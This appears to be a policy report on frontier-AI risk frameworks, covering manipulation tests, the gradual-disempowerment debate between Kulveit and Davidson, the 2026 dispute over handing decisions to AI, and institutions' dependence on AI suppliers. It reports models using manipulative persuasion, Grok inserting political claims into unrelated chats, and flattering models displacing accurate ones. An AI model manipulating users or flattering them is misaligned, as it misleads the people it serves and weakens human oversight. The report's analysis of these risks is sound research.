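In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they had not. But the extra manipulation often made no difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while portraying other people as a threat was associated with more. The model was most effective on investments and least on health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

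So a company can't estimate the danger just by having software count manipulative tactics in transcripts. It has to test the model on people, probably in several subjects and countries. Even then, the main measure of success includes people whom the model persuaded honestly. Google's threshold also requires severe harm, which researchers can't ethically cause in order to measure it, so its staff must infer that harm from much smaller effects. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these laboratory studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

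### Was OpenAI right to drop it?

One reading is that manipulation is poorly suited to testing before release. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was hard to evaluate at that stage, and more ambiguous than help with weapons or cyberattacks. The later experiments support this view. The effect Velez and colleagues measured depended heavily on what users discussed, which a developer can only guess before release. Their study also took about three months, while OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

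The gap between test results and actual harm is a reason to collect more evidence. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how often persuasive content reaches users as well as how persuasive it is. Biological weapons have a similar gap, and companies still track them. In 2023, OpenAI had also listed tests that closely resemble the ones researchers later ran, including one that measures the effect on donations.

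Monitoring after release can catch customers who use a model for propaganda, but it is much less reliable if the company itself is responsible. Velez and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. They suggest that independent auditors repeatedly give chatbots the same prompts and check whether their answers become more political.

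The less charitable reading is that OpenAI dropped a measurable risk because it was becoming inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, one level below the rating at which a release would have needed stronger safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies deprioritized risks just as their models came close to posing them. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

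Safeguards against persuasion could also reduce a model's usefulness far more than refusing questions about nerve agents does. If models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a developer might struggle to make a model less persuasive without making it less informative.

None of this establishes OpenAI's motive. OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work. Velez and colleagues' findings suggest that OpenAI was probably right not to expect a catastrophe from ordinary chatbot conversations. On balance, OpenAI had good reasons to replace its old threshold, but they didn't justify abandoning pre-release tests. Google's work shows that a company could continue them.

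### A name without a measurement

California's law doesn't list manipulation, so OpenAI almost certainly named it again in its Frontier Governance Framework because of the EU Code. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and the Preparedness Framework still leaves out persuasion.

It is less clear whether the Code influenced Google. The company added its threshold two months after the Code's final text came out, but Flynn and colleagues present it as a result of Google's own research. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reported at the time that Google had already developed tests with human participants. Google may have found it easier to add a category that it already knew how to study.

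The Code requires a risk to have measurable tiers as well as a name, and OpenAI's public document gives no tiers for manipulation. The document is only a summary, so the version that OpenAI gives to the EU's AI Office may contain them. OpenAI also published the summary more than two months before the European Commission could enforce the rules.

Because manipulation is on the list of compulsory risks, officials still have a clear basis for asking OpenAI what evidence it has about it. If a law added gradual disempowerment to the list but officials didn't press companies for evidence, companies would probably respond in a similar way, by defining the risk and promising to keep studying it.

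## Can people lose influence over society gradually without any threshold being crossed?

In principle, people could gradually lose influence over society without any threshold being crossed. No company's framework has a threshold for this harm, and it could happen even if every model passed its tests and obeyed its users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for this. It argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need.

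Critics accept much of this but disagree about who would end up with the power. They find it plausible that most people could lose influence to a small human elite, or that everyone could lose it to misaligned AI, but much less plausible that everyone could lose it to AI that follows instructions. OpenAI's criteria would exclude the harm because no test before release can show whether a model will cause it.

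### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and it can't easily crush a protest if its soldiers refuse to fire. Every institution so far has needed people, so nobody knows how well institutions would behave if they didn't need them.

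The next premise is that AI will be able to do most of what people do for these institutions, and do it better or more cheaply. People would then lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. AI could also replace officials, soldiers, police and taxpayers, so a government would need less cooperation from the people it rules.

People's loss of influence is less obvious in culture, because they would still be the audience even if AI wrote, composed and kept them company. The worry rests on the idea that cultures have always had to keep their members alive and productive, because a community whose beliefs ruined it would not last. If AI did the work, a community could hold a harmful ideology and still survive, so the ideology could keep spreading.

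People can lose influence without anyone intending it, because competition rewards the shift to AI. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty will struggle against rivals with cheaper AI, and a government that waits for a committee to decide may fall behind one that doesn't. The change could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of chatbot conversations, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, whose output may already drift away from human values. AI would also be better than people at pursuing rewards that are already bad for us, such as the profit from keeping a website's visitors hooked.

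Finally, losses in one system would make losses in the others more likely. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that would increase those profits. People surrounded by AI-made content might come to see the handover to AI as natural and resist it less in both the economy and politics. At present, voters can restrain companies and journalists can expose governments. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if these checks weaken together, none will be strong enough to repair the others. In the worst case, people could no longer obtain even basic necessities.

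Some of these premises are more certain than others. Rulers pay attention to the people they depend on, which is a familiar fact of politics. The claim that AI will replace people in nearly every role is a forecast, though it is much less far-fetched than it was in January 2025. The claim about reinforcement is the least certain, because a loss of influence in one system could just as well provoke people into using the others to reverse it.

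### A state that no longer lives on wages

An imaginary country's government raises $100 billion a year. It gets $70 billion from taxes on workers' wages and purchases, $10 billion from AI companies and $20 billion from everything else. Over the next twenty years, AI takes over most paid work. The government still raises $100 billion, but now $70 billion comes from AI companies and only $15 billion from workers.

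Suppose the government is considering spending $10 billion on schools and clinics. Before automation, healthier and better-educated workers would eventually have earned an extra $40 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury would have collected $12 billion, a net gain of $2 billion. After automation, employers have little use for the extra skills, so wages rise by only $4 billion and the treasury collects $1.2 billion, a net loss of $8.8 billion. If the government instead spent the money on power stations for data centres, and AI profits rose by $40 billion, the same tax rate would give the treasury the $2 billion net gain it used to get from schools and clinics.

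Voters may still want the schools, and a decent government may still build them, but doing so would now hurt its budget, whereas it used to help. Workers would also have less leverage. A month-long general strike would once have cost the treasury about $5.8 billion in lost tax, and would now cost it $1.25 billion. The government would be far more alarmed by the largest AI company threatening to move abroad than by such a strike.

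Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and attributes the "resource curse" largely to governments having no incentive to look after their people. It also states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi state has spent heavily on its citizens while giving them little say in how it governs. This suggests that a population could lose political influence and remain fairly comfortable.

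The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Rich democracies would enter the AI transition from a position more like Norway's. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil itself contributes to the resource curse. But an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and a heavily automated state might not.

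The example also assumes that the government can tax AI companies, which may be difficult. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards lower-taxed capital. If foreign investors own all the new capital, much of the income leaves the country untaxed. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the problem.

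*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models Britain, finds that the lasting surplus lies in the licence fees that businesses pay to AI developers. Ordinary corporation tax would capture little of this money because businesses can deduct the fees from their taxable profits. A tax on robots wouldn't capture it either, but a levy on AI revenue would.

Without such a tax, the state may become too poor to support people who have lost their wages. The tax would let it support them, but would also make it depend on the AI companies for its income. *Position* argues for passing the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to act. That would help fund the support, but it would not by itself restore the leverage that workers had.

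### Obedient models and powerless people

No model in this example has to misbehave. The tax office's model calculates each bill correctly, the companies' models make lawful profits, and the ministers' model gives honest advice about the budget. A developer that tested these models for loss of control would find no deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. People could switch off any one of the models, but they would find it much harder to do without all of them.

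The models would probably have crossed some thresholds along the way. A model that can replace most office workers can probably do much of a developer's own research, and Anthropic has already said that its threshold for automated research has been met. But even if a company applied all its planned safeguards, the imaginary country's finances would change in the same way.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin notes that developers typically test for the sudden kind, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because it suggests that somebody is making a threat, and some AI risks have no clear attacker.

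Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive and accumulative existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Existential risk is usually seen as decisive, meaning that the catastrophe happens in one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that build up until they pass a critical point. None of these harms looks existential when it occurs, and researchers normally treat them as ethical or social issues.

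Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. Together they wear down society's ability to absorb shocks, until a further shock sets off a collapse. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, the economy could grow quickly and the state could run very efficiently, but neither would be working for people. A government that watches for signs of breakdown, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, might therefore miss this one.

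### Who would end up with the power?

The most detailed published criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson. He agrees that economic and cultural competition could disempower most people, but doubts that it would disempower everyone unless the AI were misaligned.

If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but by default humans still own the machines. Davidson therefore expects the income to go to people, who could have AI invest it for them. He accepts that wealth would become very concentrated. To help people who own little, a state could tax AI and give each citizen a sum to invest, so that they could live off the returns.

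In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit replied that property is secure only while a state enforces it, so Davidson's plan makes people more dependent on the state just as the state is becoming less dependent on them. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Davidson's plan would put everyone in the pensioner's position. The plan could work only if citizens kept enough political power to protect their accounts.

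Davidson thinks people with formal power would probably keep it. His reason is that a president or the head of an AI company could use a truthful model to find out whether they were about to lose control. If they were, they would have strong reason to prevent it. He also thinks coordination would be manageable, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI.

Kulveit answered that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne to a rival.

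That objection exposes a gap, because the kings had human opponents who wanted their power, and it is unclear who the equivalent opponents would be here. Kulveit suggests the institutions themselves, because he expects ministries and companies to train AI to serve the organisation rather than any person in it. He thinks the people nominally in charge often serve their organisations already. Davidson asked why those people wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. Neither settled the point, which is probably the weakest part of the case that everyone would lose power.

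Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI model that actively represents their political interests. He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better by our own standards. In that case, refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake.

Representation would help citizens understand what was happening and organise against it, but it would not necessarily give them leverage. In the imaginary country, a citizen's model could explain to the finance minister why the schools matter, and the treasury would still lose $8.8 billion on them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues more broadly that alignment is only part of the problem, and that people would also need a stable arrangement that kept them in control while AI became more capable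 and competitive than they were at essentially everything.

Davidson concludes that convincing accounts of people gradually losing influence either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains even if a model does what its developer wants and sensibly resolves conflicts between those wants. He agrees it would disappear if a model did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But nobody knows how to build or test for this stronger kind of alignment, and frontier safety frameworks instead require something closer to the weaker kind.

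Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering models that give accurate but unwelcome answers about the long-term future. Leaders then use the remaining models and believe their answers. He found this more convincing than he had expected, although he doubted that customer demand would drive out accurate models so thoroughly. Companies need accurate models for work they can check, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects.

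Davidson sees less urgency here than with a sudden takeover by AI, or a deliberate one by people, because a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond. Jedlička (2026), a social scientist, similarly objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. Societies argue, form movements and fight over new technology, and in his view the fear of powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI arrives.

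This seems right as a criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it is less reassuring as a prediction, because a society can object loudly to AI and still keep adopting it. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), while public concern about AI was growing.

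### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

By late 2026, AI company leaders were arguing about this in public. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He said people in the industry agreed that this future was inevitable, but not that it was good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that he urged the audience to reject the consensus. On 18 November, OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which Ball presents as his own view and not necessarily the company's.

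A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the usual argument for self-driving cars, that once a machine is demonstrably safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that people should in many cases stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

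Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, which told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).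 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but it doesn't address the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise, because the path they describe consists almost entirely of AI doing tasks. In the imaginary country, employers handed over one job after another, and the government's incentives changed as a result, though nobody voted to let AI govern. Amodei partly addressed this concern when he said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit the disruption to jobs.

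OpenAI's position has a similar gap. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition as giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition between AI companies may well stop any one of them from dominating. But competition also pushes every company to replace people with cheaper AI, even when that AI isn't superintelligent.

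### Applying OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of its criteria, so the harm would need to pass each one.

Gradual disempowerment probably counts as **net new**, because no technology available before 2021 could have replaced most workers, officials and soldiers. Some precedents are older. Oil revenue could already free a few governments from relying on taxpayers, and social media was already reshaping culture.

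Gradual loss of influence arguably counts as **plausible** too, since OpenAI does not require the path to harm to be likely. Chin maps step-by-step pathways for gradual loss of control as well as for biological weapons, and even Davidson considers the story coherent. His main objection is weaker here than it may seem, because if the path ended with a few thousand people controlling everything, that would still be a severe harm to the other eight billion.

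Whether a gradual loss of influence is **severe** depends on the outcome. The harm would far exceed OpenAI's minimum if people could no longer feed themselves, but it might not reach that minimum if they remained comfortable. If incomes rose while people lost all influence over their government, there might be no deaths or economic losses to count, and a 12% rise in output would be recorded as a benefit.

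The harm is clearly not instantaneous, so it would have to be irremediable. The disagreement about time to react matters most here. In the early stages, people could still vote for a different tax system or retrain officials. Later, they might have lost the leverage to demand such changes and the skills to take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another until they are effectively permanent, while Davidson expects people to act before then. OpenAI could reasonably accept either view, because no country has yet gone through the process.

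Gradual disempowerment does not meet OpenAI's measurability criterion. Testing a model's abilities works fairly well for hacking, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous to almost anyone it is used against. Staff could also test whether a model can do a tax inspector's job, but the model would get the same score whether a country used it to help its inspectors or dismissed them all. The score also would not measure who paid the taxes or how voters responded. OpenAI could accept every premise of the argument for gradual disempowerment and still have no grounds under its own rules for tracking it.

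## What happens when institutions can no longer work without AI?

An outage or a dispute with a supplier can stop an institution that no longer works without AI. Errors can also go unnoticed because nobody on the staff can spot them. No well-documented institution fully fits this description. The clearest partial case is the Pentagon, which took about seven months in 2026 to remove one company's models from its systems and then replaced them with other companies' models.

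Dependency on AI is easier to study than gradual disempowerment because it can affect a single hospital within a few years, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies. The evidence on lost skills is mixed. Banks in the EU must already plan for losing an important technology supplier, though they can usually comply by switching to another.

### What counts as dependency

An organisation that uses an AI system is dependent on it, or on its supplier, if it could not go back to doing or checking the work without that system or supplier within a tolerable time. A court that uses a model to summarise filings is not dependent if its clerks could start reading the filings again next week. The tolerable time may be minutes for an emergency department and a month for a planning office.

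An organisation can fail this test even if its staff have kept all their skills. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and has 100 caseworkers who each decide 10. With AI, each caseworker can decide 50, so the office keeps only 20 caseworkers. If the AI stops working, those 20 can decide only 200 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 800 a day. A week's outage would leave a manageable backlog of 4,000 claims. If the office lost the system for good and needed 125 working days to hire and train replacements, the backlog would reach 100,000.

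The fivefold speedup in this example may be modest. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American official who says they can do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, but an office that cut its staff because of a twelvefold gain would find it very hard to go back to working without AI.

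### Staff lose skills they no longer practise

As AI takes over routine cases, experienced staff practise less and their skills fade. Later they retire, and their successors have never done the work without AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000, the share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about 60 fewer patients in every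 thousand (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025).

Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise, and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. Other explanations are possible, because the study did not randomly assign doctors' exposure to AI and the two groups of patients differed somewhat. The researchers adjusted for several differences but did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of doctors losing skills to AI only in this study.

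A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), reached a more reassuring result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

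The trial could have missed a modest decline, especially because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest how both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be temporary.

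If so, a hospital could recover from losing its AI, although doctors might miss growths in some patients in the meantime. Neither study shows what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start, since even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 examinations. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better afterwards, but the study included only six doctors. It is too early to conclude that AI generally makes doctors worse. Doctors also still hold the instrument and look at the screen during a colonoscopy with AI, so they get much more practice than a caseworker who only approves a model's decisions.

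### Knowledge moves to the supplier

An organisation also adapts to a particular model. Its staff learn which instructions work and where the model tends to go wrong, and its programmers connect the model to databases and other software. But the supplier decides when to change or retire the model. After a few years, much of what the organisation knows about doing its own work may be useful only with that supplier's product.

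A contract dispute inadvertently tested the American government's dependence on AI. Anthropic wanted contracts that ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months to do so.

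The Department of Health and Human Services shut off Claude immediately. Thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, an agency leader told The Hill. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were still available, but an employee of the department's Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work. The employee also said the agency had spent a year training reviewers. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an older OpenAI model with information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar.

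The Pentagon had a harder task because the software company Palantir had built Claude into Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps select targets. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military kept using Claude in its campaign in Iran while it waited for a replacement. Such a change is slow, according to Scientific American, because staff have to remove each connection separately, the replacement has to pass security reviews, and operators have to learn how a new model fails. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report, put its completion in early October. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was in too many systems.

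Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said the switch had gone very well and that Maven's users much preferred the newer ChatGPT. He had an incentive to say this because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, but better models from competitors would also make a forced switch easier.

These cases are good evidence of dependence on a supplier but weaker evidence of dependence on AI itself, because the agencies could switch to another model and didn't have to find out whether their staff could manage without one. Some managers are making that harder to find out. One official told Vincent that his staff must run all work through AI at least once before bringing it to him.

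### Reviewers stop being able to check the output

Many organisations plan to keep a person in charge of the final decision, but this helps only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

A caseworker in the imaginary benefits office works seven and a half hours a day and used to spend 45 minutes on each claim. She now handles 50 claims a day, which leaves nine minutes for each. In that time she can check that the model's reasoning sounds sensible and look up a fact or two, but she can't repeat the work. If the model is usually right, she will find very few errors and will probably start to look less carefully. Newer colleagues may not know what a wrong decision looks like. Eventually the office may have no recent decisions made without AI to compare with the model's, so it could not estimate how often the model is wrong.

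Medicine offers a hint of the early stages of this dependence. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking possible growths. The doctors may have been searching less of the picture themselves. Eye movements alone can't show whether they were using their attention efficiently or risked missing whatever the AI missed.

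The obvious remedy is to have a second model check the first, which can catch many errors and costs very little. It works badly if both models make the same mistakes, and it leaves the office dependent on AI both to do the work and to check it.

### Many organisations fail together

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without the sudden shock that people usually fear, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

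In the model, two employers rank the same applicants and take turns, in random order, hiring their favourite among those still available. Each can use its own staff's ranking or buy an algorithm's ranking from a single supplier. The staff rankings are independent of each other, but if both employers buy the algorithm's ranking, they use the same one.

A simplified example shows how this can backfire. Two hospitals each want to hire one doctor. One applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each hospital's own panel ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her last.

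If both hospitals use their own panels, the first to choose hires her 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second panel has its own 60% chance of recognising her, so her overall chance of being hired is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. If both use the algorithm, her chance is only 80%, because the second hospital repeats the first one's mistake.

| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that hospital 1 hires her | Chance that hospital 2 hires her | Chance that either does |
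|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Hospital 1 only | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Hospital 1 improves from 42% to 56% by switching to the algorithm. Hospital 2 then improves from 36% to 40% by switching too. Although each made a sensible choice, both hospitals are now worse off than when they started. The applicant is also worse off, because a mistake by one algorithm now shuts her out of both hospitals.

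Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate humans are, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap if two conditions hold. The employer who chooses second must do better, on average, with a fresh ranking than with the next name on the shared one, and must benefit when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. Not every shared algorithm is harmful. If the algorithm in the example were right 90% of the time, both hospitals would be better off sharing it. The example assumes that the two panels make unrelated mistakes, but real panels often share prejudices.

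The losses may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on how much quality is lost in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. This is reassuring about average quality, but the model does not cover what happens when the shared system stops working.

#### Outages

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half of one another. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reported that the failures affected programming tools as well as chatbots, and that all three companies restored service in less than four hours. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, none of the companies identified a common cause, and Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no major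 incident at the time. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) also lists Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged a problem.

The overlap between the ChatGPT and Claude outages on 3 September may have been a coincidence, though an unlikely one. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own availability figures for the previous 90 days, which were 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, they would both be down for about three minutes in 90 days (0.0036 × 0.006 of the time). An organisation that pays for one as a backup for the other is relying on such overlaps being this rare, but on 3 September its backup would have been down too.

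AI companies also depend on their own suppliers. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage of nearly seven hours on 23 July to botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. After a partial recovery, the provider's automatic defences against attacks caused further disruption. Two AI companies that used the same provider could have outages at the same time, even if their models had nothing in common.

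There is little public evidence of serious harm from these outages. ITPro quotes a warning that the effects of even short interruptions can spread through customer service and software development, but the warning does not measure actual harm. Most organisations can evidently cope with a few hours without AI, but it is unknown how they would manage for a few months.

### Rules that treat dependence on a supplier as a risk

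Financial regulators have gone furthest in managing dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, firms must consider whether they could easily replace the supplier. They must also have a tested plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting their business. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical to the whole sector and inspect it directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist developer of AI models.

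A bank's plan for leaving a supplier can involve switching to another one or bringing the work back in-house. So a bank that could replace Claude with Gemini over a weekend might comply even if none of its staff could assess a loan without AI. The Act was written to keep services running, and a second supplier often does that better than in-house work, though it does much less to preserve anyone's ability to check the AI's output.

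The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, warned that generative AI relies on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models (FSB, 2025). It proposed indicators of how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could find a substitute. But it found this dependence particularly difficult to monitor, partly because data are limited and AI systems keep changing.

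In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms, including managing supplier concentration and planning for continuity, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Another practice calls for human oversight suited to the importance and complexity of each use. As summarized by the law firm Linklaters, it does not specify whether the overseers should be able to do the work themselves. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, the FSB's chair expressed concern that AI-driven cyberattacks could undermine confidence in markets, especially because firms share a few suppliers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

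These rules place the duty on the organisation that uses the AI, which makes sense because a bank knows its own staff and systems far better than Anthropic does. But both schemes cover only finance, so a court or a benefits office has no equivalent duty under either. Neither scheme gives anyone a reason to delay the release of a model.

### Is AI different from electricity?

On one view, dependence on AI is a sign that it is useful, and the sensible response is to make the supply reliable. A modern hospital could not operate for long without electricity, and few people consider that a reason to use less of it. Companies that moved to cloud computing often became more reliable, because Amazon and Microsoft run data centres better than most of their customers could. People have also lost many skills, such as calculating with logarithm tables, without much regret.

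Much of this is right, and some of the problem may disappear as the industry matures. Thirteen hours of downtime in 90 days is about 53 hours a year, far more than a typical household in a rich country spends without power, but better engineering should reduce that. An organisation could also keep an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own servers. No supplier could withdraw the model, so it could serve as a backup, like a hospital's generator.

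However, electricity is the same whichever company supplies it, while each AI model fails in its own way, so institutions have to test a replacement and learn how to use it. Power cuts are also obvious, as was CrowdStrike's disruptive faulty update in 2024, which left screens blank. But a model can produce fluent, wrong answers for months, and a backup model does not help if nobody knows to switch to it.

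Anthropic negotiated with the government over how its AI could be used, whereas electricity companies don't usually negotiate over what customers do with their power. Many people would support Anthropic's reasons, but the government's response cut off access to its AI for agencies that had no part in the dispute.

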